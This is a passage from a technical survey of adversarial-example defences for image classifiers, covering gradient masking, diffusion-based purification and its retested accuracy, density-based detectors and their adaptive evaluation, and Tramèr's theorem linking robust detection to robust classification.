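*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this difficulty offers little protection. A defence masks its gradients when adversarial examples still exist but are hard for an attack to find by following the slope of the loss. The gradient may be missing or wrong, vary randomly between runs, or vanish or explode over a long chain of computations.

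A defense may be masking gradients if a single large step beats many small ones, or if an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Lamb and colleagues noticed another sign in Defense-GAN's results. One MNIST classifier kept 98.8% accuracy against FGSM when the attacker had full access, but at most 93.1% against FGSM examples made on a substitute network. An attacker with full access can also use a substitute network, so 98.8% could not be the true worst case.

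Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack classifiers protected by a purifier g. The attack runs an image x through the purifier, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image g(x), and applies that gradient to x as if the purifier had changed nothing. This works when g(x) is close to x, which is usually the aim of purification. BPDA cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9% under the same limit on perturbation size. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

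Defense-GAN also had a problem that better gradients would not fix. Athalye and colleagues searched directly over the generator's codes, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier makes a mistake and c sets the balance between the two terms. Every search found an image that the generator could produce, that stayed close to the original digit and that the classifier got wrong. On average, the changes were only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool the undefended classifier. These adversarial examples lie on the generator's own manifold, so a perfect projection would leave them exactly as they are.

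The real Defense-GAN did better than a perfect projection would have, because its imprecise search moved these images away from the points the attacker had chosen. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 55%, using changes of up to about 4 in Euclidean distance. Some of the remaining robustness apparently came from the inaccuracy of the search, which is a poor reason to trust the defense.

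### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model can remove many levels of noise, which makes it better suited to purification than a denoiser trained only on small noise. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) uses a diffusion model in two stages.

1. Mix the input x with random Gaussian noise n to get √α · x + √(1 − α) · n, where α is between 0 and 1.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the gradient of the log density of images with that much noise, and the image moves in that direction. Most versions also add a little fresh noise.

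The noise added in the first stage is meant to hide the perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable, but it is less effective than its size on each pixel suggests. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and α equal to 0.9, the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.32, ten times an 8/255 perturbation. But a CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every pixel by 8/255 has a total length of 1.74, or 1.65 after scaling by √α. The noise along the direction of the perturbation still has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the perturbation stands out by about five standard deviations, and removing it depends mainly on the denoiser.

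In theory, a perfect denoiser would favour a purified image x̂ in proportion to

p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α))),

where p is the density of natural images. The output should therefore be a natural image near the input. But the formula contains no label, so a natural image of the wrong class can also score well.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that the denoiser is itself a neural network that an attacker can fool. A gradient attack on the whole system searches for an input that makes the denoiser produce images the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes the attacker as optimising the denoiser's parameters, although only the inputs change. The theorem removes the guarantee that the output is natural, but finding out how large a perturbation the attacker needs takes experiments.

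### Claimed and retested accuracy

Testing DiffPure properly takes a lot of computation, because an exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step and the purifier behaves differently on each run. The standard way to handle the randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes an improved purifier, found earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and ran its own with exact gradients and many draws. Liu and Wei (2025) collected results from several groups in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. All the figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

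| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | AutoAttack with estimated gradients | 70.64% |
| Retest recommending exact gradients | PGD, averaged over random draws | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD, averaged over many random draws | 45.83% |
| Test with randomness controlled | attacker knows the random draws | 16.8% |

The first retest result was about 24 points lower than the original claim. It is still far better than PixelDefend's 9%, but well below the 75.28% of the most robust adversarially trained model on RobustBench.

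The interpretation of the 16.8% is more controversial. An attacker normally knows how a defence generates its random numbers but can't predict the next ones, and Athalye and colleagues assumed the same in their retests. For an attacker who can submit an image only once, 46% is therefore the more relevant estimate. The 16.8% measures how much the purifier protects when the attacker doesn't have to deal with randomness. The difference of about 30 points depends on attackers failing to find a perturbation that works for most random draws.

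An attacker who can resubmit an image needs it to work only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that testing a single purification understates this risk. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to an error, robustness fell below 17.19%. That measure is harsh, since a random purifier sometimes makes mistakes even on clean images, and more attempts expose more of these mistakes. It suits a spam filter, where senders can try as often as they like.

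Kassis and colleagues also found bugs in earlier attacks that used supposedly exact gradients. In some, rounding made the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels when purifying an image than when computing the gradient. Others averaged over too few draws. With the bugs fixed, ordinary gradient attacks did better than those designed for diffusion purifiers, including *DiffHammer*.

### What purification does to an image

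Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moves adversarial images farther from the clean originals, although Nie and co-authors had described it as recovering them. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after. A measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. They found the same pattern with ImageNet photographs, other attacks and random noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it.

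As a group, the purified images resembled clean images more closely than the adversarial images did. But purifiers that brought the distribution of purified images closer to that of clean images were not consistently more robust. This casts some doubt on the idea that purification works by returning images to regions of high density, because a purifier can do this without protecting the classifier.

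Liu and Wei offer another explanation. When they purified the same image with different random draws, the outputs moved in very different directions, with an average correlation of 0.22. The correlation was 0.93 when they fixed the draws and varied the image slightly. With fixed draws, purification shrank the radius of a neighbourhood of images from about 1.0 to 0.24. A perturbation therefore moves the purified image much less than it moves the input, even though the purified image is far from the original. The amount of shrinkage predicted how much robustness remained once the attacker knew the draws.

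This shrinkage comes from the gradients of the log density, which point towards the manifold. It happens mainly in directions that leave the manifold, so changes along the manifold largely remain. Density therefore helps mainly against off-manifold attacks, where the case for using it was already strongest.

### Randomness as part of the defence

Defenders have often tuned the amount of randomness they use. *Purify++* (2023) varied its strength from 0 to 1 and found that robust accuracy was highest at a strength of 0.75. In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022), accuracy under PGD fell from 91% to 10% as the denoising became deterministic. The paper concluded that randomness makes the model less fragile.

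The result could equally mean that randomness made the attack fail. The retest in *ADBM* used a stronger attack and found a much smaller effect. Accuracy was 45.83% with random denoising steps and 41.21% with deterministic ones. Deterministic denoising in a single step gave 41.41%, so using a hundred steps did not improve accuracy. These tests used 512 images, so each figure has a margin of error of about four points, and the gap between random and deterministic denoising is only slightly larger than that.

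Kassis and colleagues suggest using the randomness differently, by purifying several copies of an image and taking the most common label, so that one unlucky draw matters less. They found that this partly improved robustness. They also designed an attack that changes many neighbouring pixels together, which reduced accuracy to nearly zero even against the vote. That attack does not follow the usual ℓ∞ limit, so the result isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

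Some variants come with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, but the guarantees cover only small ℓ2 perturbations and require thousands of noisy copies of each input. Kassis and colleagues did not attack these variants, so their results do not affect the guarantees.

### How defenders test now

Researchers working on purification have since mostly accepted the criticism of the early tests. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) uses 200 steps of PGD with averaged gradients, and *NADD* (2026) averages each gradient over 20 random draws. These tests are much better than the early ones, though Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 draws.

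Some researchers still use BPDA because exact gradients through the denoiser are too demanding to compute, as in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). But BPDA assumes that the purifier barely changes its input, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. BPDA works well against blurring or JPEG compression but much less well against diffusion, so robust accuracy measured only with BPDA is likely to overstate a diffusion purifier's robustness. Lamb and colleagues' 67.1% came from the same mistake on a smaller scale.

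Simpler transformations are vulnerable to attackers who know the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages from screenshots. Against such an attacker, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% with random noise and no denoising. The attack averaged over only two noise draws per step, so a stronger one might have lowered the 12.1% figure further.

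## Do density detectors hold against an attacker who knows them?

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner measured how much harder an attack becomes when it also has to evade a detector. They tested ten detectors, including the kernel density score of Feinman and colleagues. They considered an attacker who doesn't know a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

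### Kernel density

On MNIST, the kernel density score detected adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then optimised the attack against the classifier and the detector together, and it fooled both. Avoiding detection raised the average ℓ2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, which is about where people begin to notice something wrong with the digit.

In a further test, the detector's data was hidden from the attacker. The defender built the density estimate from 95% of the training images, and the attacker built a separate one from the other 5%. The attack still succeeded, with changes to the images no larger than before. Samples from the same distribution give similar density estimates, so an attacker can learn roughly where the dense regions are without the defender's data.

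The rise to 3.81 probably overstates the protection, because the test was harder on the attacker than a real system would be. Carlini and Wagner required adversarial images to have a higher density than half of the training images, so even a defender who rejected half of all natural inputs could do no better than guess. A practical detector might reject only 1% or 5% of natural inputs, so the attacker could settle for a lower density and, presumably, a smaller change to the image.

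On CIFAR-10, the attacker didn't have to adapt, because the ordinary attack had already raised the density score for 80% of images. The detector did not increase the size of the change the attacker needed to make.

### Local dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance

Ma and colleagues ran their own adaptive test of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), penalising the attack for producing a high LID. The attack never succeeded. Because it could change the image by any amount, Athalye and colleagues took its failure as a sign that the search was getting stuck. LID depends on an image's nearest neighbours, which change as the image moves, so a gradient computed from the current neighbours poorly predicts how LID will change.

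Athalye and colleagues then evaded the LID detector with an attack that ignored it and looked only for images that the network would misclassify with high confidence. Changing pixels by at most 0.015, or about 4/255, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of unmodified images. A likely reason is that an image barely across the boundary has neighbours from both classes, which raises its LID, while an image far inside the wrong class has neighbours mostly from that class. A high LID would then be a by-product of attacks that stop near the boundary. Athalye and colleagues add that Ma and colleagues meant LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

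To test their Mahalanobis detector against an attacker with full knowledge, Lee and colleagues generated "garbage" images by searching for inputs whose features lay close to a class mean. They found that their small preliminary shift of the input made these images much easier to detect. This test doesn't measure whether an attacker can disguise a slightly altered photograph, because the images didn't have to stay close to a natural one. They also argued that full knowledge is a strong assumption, since an attacker would need information about the training data to compute the class means and covariance.

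*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) addresses that argument by testing a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10, with a threshold that flags 5% of natural images. The detector caught every image from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but none after the attack was adapted to do so. The adapted attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to separate data that the attacker never used, also caught none. The attacker only had to know that the defender used some kind of distance between features.

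The perturbations in this experiment were very large, though, which made the attack easier. Their ℓ2 length was about 12, seven times that of a change of 8/255 to every pixel. The result therefore doesn't show how the detector would do within the usual budgets, but other tests suggest that it would not do well. Fort pushed a strong Mahalanobis detector's AUC below 50% with changes of only 1/255, although the inputs were unfamiliar images and not adversarial copies of familiar ones. In GeoDetect's adaptive test, LID and neighbour distance lost most of their accuracy on several models.

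*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) suggests why all the distance scores can fail. If the features of natural and adversarial inputs overlap, no distance threshold can separate them. An attack that doesn't take the detector into account may produce features in the overlap only occasionally, so the detector can perform very well in a test. An adaptive attack searches for the overlap, and a small one may be enough. The paper proposes training the network to reduce the overlap, but this defense depends on whether training can control the features of perturbed inputs.

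### Why developers' own tests fall short

These failures changed how researchers test defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no new defences had an adaptive evaluation in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet they circumvented all thirteen defences they examined in 2020, almost all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests.

Roth and co-authors designed one of the thirteen defenses, a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift too much. They claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and that an attack adapted to the noise rarely got past it. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks leave an image either unusually close to the decision boundary or unusually far beyond it, and that the detector was detecting this. Their attack instead gave the altered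 image nearly the same class scores as an ordinary image from another class. Its final version fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images.

Copying the features of an ordinary image threatens every density score, whether it uses kernels, Mahalanobis distance or neighbours, because the copied features have an ordinary density. Better density estimation can't prevent this, but a network whose features are hard to change can help. Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier evidence that matching another image's scores is hard on adversarially trained networks.

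They also retested a detector by Yin and co-authors that they had at first expected to hold. It was simple and used adversarial training, and its developers had tested it with a sensible adaptive attack. Each class had its own detector. An image had to satisfy only the detector for its predicted class, but the developers' attack tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, which wasted much of its perturbation budget. Attacking one wrong class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another.

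Such mistakes are easy to make because a failed attack and a strong defence both produce high robust accuracy. Many developers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without working out how theirs might fail. Others had combined so many goals in one attack that it achieved none of them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so a detector's success against known attacks is poor evidence that it will stop new ones.

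Newer work on detectors has taken some of this advice. *GraphRectify* (2026), for example, includes attacks in its final evaluation that aim to both fool the classifier and evade the detector. But detectors still have no standard test. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for classifiers, can't be applied directly to a model that rejects inputs, so each detector needs its own attack. Readers then have to judge whether the developers tried hard enough to break their own detector.

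### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's theorem states that a detector robust at ε implies the existence of a slow classifier that is equally robust at ε/2. Because researchers know much more about how robust a classifier can be than about how robust a detector can be, they can use the theorem to judge claims about a detector's robustness without attacking it.

If a detector D is robust at distance ε on an input x with correct label y, then D accepts x and labels it y, and at every point within ε of x it either outputs y or rejects. The classifier C outputs D's label whenever D accepts the input. If D rejects the input, C outputs D's label for any accepted point within ε/2 of it, or guesses if there is none.

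Suppose that an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If D accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If D rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts x. The search may find some other point x′ first, but by the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

D accepts x′, and x′ is within ε of x, so its label is also y. C therefore classifies every point within ε/2 of x correctly. This holds for every input on which D is robust, so C is at least as robust at ε/2 as D is at ε. On clean inputs, C is at least as accurate as D, because it returns D's label whenever D accepts the input.

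The proof does not depend on D's rule for rejecting inputs, so it applies to density detectors. It also holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender encodes one bit as either 00000 or 11111. Flipping up to four digits can't turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to four errors. If at most two digits flip, the string is still closer to the original codeword, so the receiver can correct the errors. For example, 01001 must have started as 00000. A code that detects four errors can therefore correct two. In Tramèr's analogy, natural images are the codewords and adversarial perturbations are the errors. C's search corresponds to the receiver's search for the nearest codeword.

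Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector classifies the input, then looks for any point within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. Suppose x has label y, and an attacker moves it to x̂, up to ε away, where the classifier gives a wrong label. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. Since the classifier is robust on x, it labels the midpoint y. This differs from its label for x̂, so the detector rejects x̂.

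Unlike the other direction, this one reduces accuracy on clean inputs. The new detector also rejects clean inputs that lie too close to a boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### How much does the slowness matter?

Nobody has a feasible way to run C's search for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast detector that is robust at ε, even if every fast classifier is fragile at ε/2. It also doesn't extend results about the computational difficulty of robust classification to detection. For some artificial distributions, researchers have proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible. A robust detector for those distributions could still be easy to learn, because it would imply only a slow robust classifier.

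However, limits that come from the data apply to all classifiers, fast or slow, so they also apply to detectors. On some tasks, any classifier that is very accurate on clean inputs must do badly under attack. If this trade-off holds for classifiers at perturbation size ε/2, it also holds for any detector at ε.

The theorem's practical use depends on whether unlimited computing time could make a classifier much more robust. If it could, a detector might imply an astonishingly robust slow classifier without being astonishing itself. Tramèr doesn't know of a proof either way but thinks it unlikely, because the main obstacle to robustness seems to be a shortage of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and its errors appear on new images. Schmidt and co-authors proved, for a synthetic task, that robustness can require more data no matter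 how much computation is available. The slow classifier C has no more training data than the detector D had. It also only searches around the finished detector, which presumably helps less than using unlimited computing time to train a better model.

Defences with mathematical guarantees closely fit the theorem's factor of two. At the time, a certified CIFAR-10 classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a slow method could in principle certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby point. But it suggests that being able to reject inputs lets current methods cover perturbations about twice as large, and not much larger.

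### A plausibility check

To check a detector's claim, one works out the robust accuracy it implies and compares this with the best classifier at half the budget. A detector can fail on an input because the classifier gets the clean version wrong, because the detector raises a false alarm on the clean version, or because it misses an attack. Adding the three rates gives an upper limit on the share of failures, so

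robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (clean error + missed attacks + false alarms).

The sum may count some inputs twice, in which case the real claim is even stronger.

Tramèr applies the theorem to a detector that Raghuram and co-authors published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 4, the detector had a clean error of 5%, missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks and raised false alarms on at most 20% of natural images. Its robust accuracy would then be at least 1 − (0.05 + 0.19 + 0.20) = 56%. The theorem would imply that a slow classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2, while the best real classifier at that budget had 10%.

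The claim for the same detector on MNIST could not be true, because it allowed changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often submit a real image of another digit, which no detector should reject.

Tramèr repeated the check for 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The table includes the three density-related scores, the detector by Raghuram and co-authors, and the one by Roth and co-authors that tests an image with noise.

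| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at ε/2, about 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and co-authors | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
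| Noise test (Roth and co-authors) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of these papers tested a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats the results as claims about the worst attack. This is a little unfair to Ma and colleagues, who didn't intend a defence. But readers often interpret detection rates this way, and the check shows why they shouldn't. Tramèr compares this to one of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong: the method appears to give a much stronger result that its authors never discuss.

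The check can expose extravagant claims, but modest ones have to be tested with an attack, because a detector can pass the check and still be useless. The noise test by Roth and co-authors was one of the two that passed, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The kernel density score failed by only seven points, so 43% looks nearly reasonable, but the score made Carlini and Wagner's attack no harder. They had fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an average ℓ2 change of 0.169, one-sixteenth of the budget in the table.

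Some modest-looking figures also imply implausibly high robustness. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 75% of an equal mix of natural and adversarial images, and accepts 90% of the natural ones. It must then catch 60% of the attacks. If the classifier gets 10% of clean images wrong, the implied robust accuracy is at least 1 − (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10) = 40%. With an ℓ2 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, that would be four times the robust accuracy of the best classifier in 2021 at half the budget.

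Classifiers have improved since Tramèr made these comparisons. His baseline had 79% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, and a straight line between those figures gives about 66% at 8/255. The RobustBench record at 8/255 that Bunzel lists in 2026 is 75.28%. But the Mahalanobis detector's results imply 81% at 10/255, which is still higher than anything on the leaderboard, since robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows.

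A claim that a CIFAR-10 detector has well over 75% robust accuracy at 16/255 would be surprising, because such a detector would imply a slow classifier that beats the new record at 8/255. The claim would be even more surprising if the detector were trained on CIFAR-10 alone, because the leading method for training robust classifiers uses large numbers of synthetic images.

### The case for imperfect detectors

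These tests assume an unusually capable attacker, since few can inspect a company's classifier, let alone its detector. But when both are hidden, most of the protection comes from hiding the classifier. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one using only the other. The attack needed an average change of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for an attacker who could see the network. Adding a detector that the attacker also couldn't see raised the average only to 5.3. That detector was a class for adversarial images built into the network, not a density score, but the kernel density test with separate data supports the same conclusion.

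How much secrecy a defender can count on is a matter of judgement. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and query the model. Secrecy stops some attacks. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks prepared on a substitute network typically succeed less than half the time, unless the substitute is very similar to the target. A defender who relies on this has to keep the weights secret for as long as the model is in use.

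A detector might also be worth having if it makes attacks harder. Nearly doubling the change needed on MNIST is useful when a person will look at the image. On photographs, a similar increase can be invisible. The uncertainty measure that Feinman and colleagues had paired with kernel density nearly doubled the change needed on CIFAR-10, but the changes were still too small to make the altered images look different from the originals. Adding to an attack's computing time is less useful. Athalye and colleagues don't count it at all, because they consider a defence no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

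The best evidence for detectors comes from adding them to a network that is already robust. *Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) started with an adversarially trained classifier and attached small encoders to its early layers. Each encoder maps a layer's activations to a latent space in which images of the same class lie close together. As in Papernot and McDaniel's method, the detector compares the classifier's prediction with the labels of the nearest training images, in this case ten, and rejects the input if too many disagree. Encoders deeper in the network helped less, because at those layers an adversarial image already resembles its target class.

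The table gives the share of adversarial images that the classifier handled correctly, alone and with the detector. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | Attack | Classifier alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 91.2% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | adaptive | 92.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | PGD | 22.6% | 79.7% |
| SVHN | adaptive | 28.9% | 51.3% |

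On SVHN, the detector added 57 points against ordinary PGD but 22 against the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack did slightly worse than PGD against the classifier alone, as one would expect if evading the detector used up part of its budget. The remaining benefit is also believable by Tramèr's standard, since it implies a slow classifier with about 51% robust accuracy at 0.025, or somewhat less after subtracting false alarms, and the fast classifier already had 22.6% at twice that distance. But Zizzo and colleagues designed the adaptive attack themselves, and a stronger one could well reduce the 22 points further.

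A detector can also be useful because it lets a service respond to attacks. If the service suspends an account at the first detected attack, an attacker who evades detection 40% of the time will lose most accounts on the first try. This works only if the attacker has to experiment on the live system. An attacker who can practise on a similar model, with a density estimate from similar data, may be able to prepare an image that passes the first time.

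## If the density were known exactly, would that be enough?

Every detector so far has used an estimate of density, and some of the failures could be due to errors in those estimates. A few thousand training images per class is little data for estimating density in a latent space of several hundred dimensions. But even a defender who knew the exact density of natural data at every point would have to choose the coordinates in which to measure it, and an attacker could still look for errors that are extremely rare yet close to almost every input.

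### Density depends on the coordinates

Let x be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere, and let z = x². Squaring is reversible on this range, so z carries the same information as x. But the density of z is 1/(2x), which is 1 at x = 0.5 and 5 at x = 0.1, because squaring squeezes small numbers together. For example, the values of x from 0.09 to 0.11 span a width of 0.02, while their squares span only 0.004. Both intervals hold 2% of the probability mass, so the density is five times as high in the narrower one. A detector that rejects the 10% of inputs with the lowest density would reject every x above 0.9 if it used z, but would have no basis for rejecting any input if it used x.

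For a reversible change of coordinates f in any number of dimensions, the rule is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume there. An equal stretch everywhere, such as a change of units, leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, but a neural network stretches some neighbourhoods much more than others.

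Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a continuous, reversible change of coordinates can make the density at every point equal its score. The construction alters only one coordinate, stretching it where the score is below the original density and compressing it where the score is above. Even if the data must follow a standard Gaussian distribution both before and after the change, some reversible change of coordinates swaps the densities of a familiar point and an unfamiliar one.

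Their most intuitive example is a picture of mostly near-black pixels with a few white ones. A person would call the white pixels anomalies. But the white pixels are all almost the same colour, while the near-black ones spread over many shades, so the exact density is the same for both. A detector using the exact density would accept the white pixels and flag one particular shade of dark grey.

A defender who picks a layer of a network also picks the coordinates in which density is measured. Even if two layers held the same information about every image and both densities were known exactly, the more unusual of two images in one layer could be the less unusual in the other.

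These are existence proofs, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design a layer to mislead a density score. Detection results on ordinary attacks suggest that some layers work well. But that evidence comes from testing layers on known attacks, and the density adds no guarantee for new ones. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that the defender needs prior knowledge of what the anomalies look like, which is hard to get when an attacker chooses them.

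Some quantities stay the same when the coordinates change. The probability mass of a region does, although someone still has to choose the region. The ratio of two densities at the same point does too, because both densities change by the same factor. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any reversible linear change if the defender recalculates the means and the covariance, but not under a nonlinear change such as squaring.

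### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Models that estimate the density of images directly make a related mistake on a large scale. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalising flow, a reversible network that maps images to a Gaussian distribution and computes their density with the change-of-coordinates rule. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

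They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, that difference makes the density of the unfamiliar house numbers about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high. A model trained on pictures of clothes also gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothes, at 1.833 bits against 2.958. PixelCNNs, the kind of model that PixelDefend used to detect and purify attacks, had the same fault, and so did variational autoencoders. A Glow model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers.

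The stretching term in the formula doesn't fully explain the house numbers' higher density. In the original Glow model, the house numbers fell in slightly less dense parts of the Gaussian, as they should, and the stretching term more than made up for it. But when Nalisnick and colleagues restricted Glow to transformations that stretch every image equally, the house numbers still had the higher density. They traced the difference in these restricted models largely to the variances of the two datasets. Data with lower variance can have a higher density. For example, if a model is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, points from a Gaussian with the same centre and standard deviation 0.5 will have a higher density on average than the model's own samples.

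*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) suggests that this pattern is much more general. It ranked CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of network. Smooth pictures with plain backgrounds had the highest densities, and busy, textured ones the lowest. The rankings correlated with how well JPEG compresses each picture, at 0.90 for a PixelCNN, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.58 for I-JEPA, which learns features without generating images. Lu and colleagues also trained iGPT, a model that predicts pixels in sequence, on a single complicated image. Its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of about 0.95 with that of the fully trained model. The exception was DINOv2, another feature-learning network, whose ranking had almost no correlation with most of the others. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10.

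Simple images tend to get higher likelihoods, which limits how well a likelihood threshold can defend against attacks. A perturbation adds fine detail, so it tends to lower an image's likelihood, as PixelDefend showed. But the threshold must be low enough to accept clean photographs of cluttered streets, so it will probably also accept a perturbed photograph of an aeroplane against an empty sky.

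Researchers are still proposing corrections. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) perturbs each input before scoring it, with stronger perturbations for inputs that look less like a stored set of familiar examples. Familiar images then usually get higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. The correction works even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the comparison with stored examples and little from the flow's density.

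### Typical sets

A distribution can be densest where samples almost never fall. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at a typical sample. But there is so little volume near the centre that practically every sample lies in a thin shell about √3,072, or 55, from it. If the centre represents a uniformly grey picture, the model assigns that picture the highest density but will almost never generate one like it.

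The shell is an example of a typical set, which contains the points whose log density is close to the average for the distribution. In symbols, x is typical if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x), called the entropy, and ε here is a small tolerance. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes to reject inputs outside this set, whether their density is too low or too high. This would explain how a model can prefer house numbers to its own training data without ever generating one.

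Their test averages the log densities of a batch of inputs and compares the result with the average for the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, and wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It failed when the two sets of images had similar likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothes, the test couldn't distinguish clothes from letters even in batches of 25. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images were, if anything, more typical than real faces.

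Adversarial images would be harder for the test to catch than these datasets were. An adversarial image doesn't come in a batch, and the test constrains only its log density, which leaves the attacker free to change it in thousands of other directions. Typicality also depends on the coordinates, just as density does.

### Rare errors close to most inputs

Even in well-chosen coordinates, a region's probability mass is a poor guide to its distance from typical inputs. Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian in n dimensions, and a classifier is wrong exactly where the first coordinate exceeds 3.09. These errors have a probability mass of 0.001. Half of all inputs have a positive first coordinate and so lie within 3.09 of an error. If the errors start at 4.75 instead, their mass falls to 0.000001, but half of all inputs still lie within 4.75 of one. A typical input in 3,072 dimensions has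 a length of about 55, so making errors a thousand times rarer increases this distance from 6% of that length to 9%.

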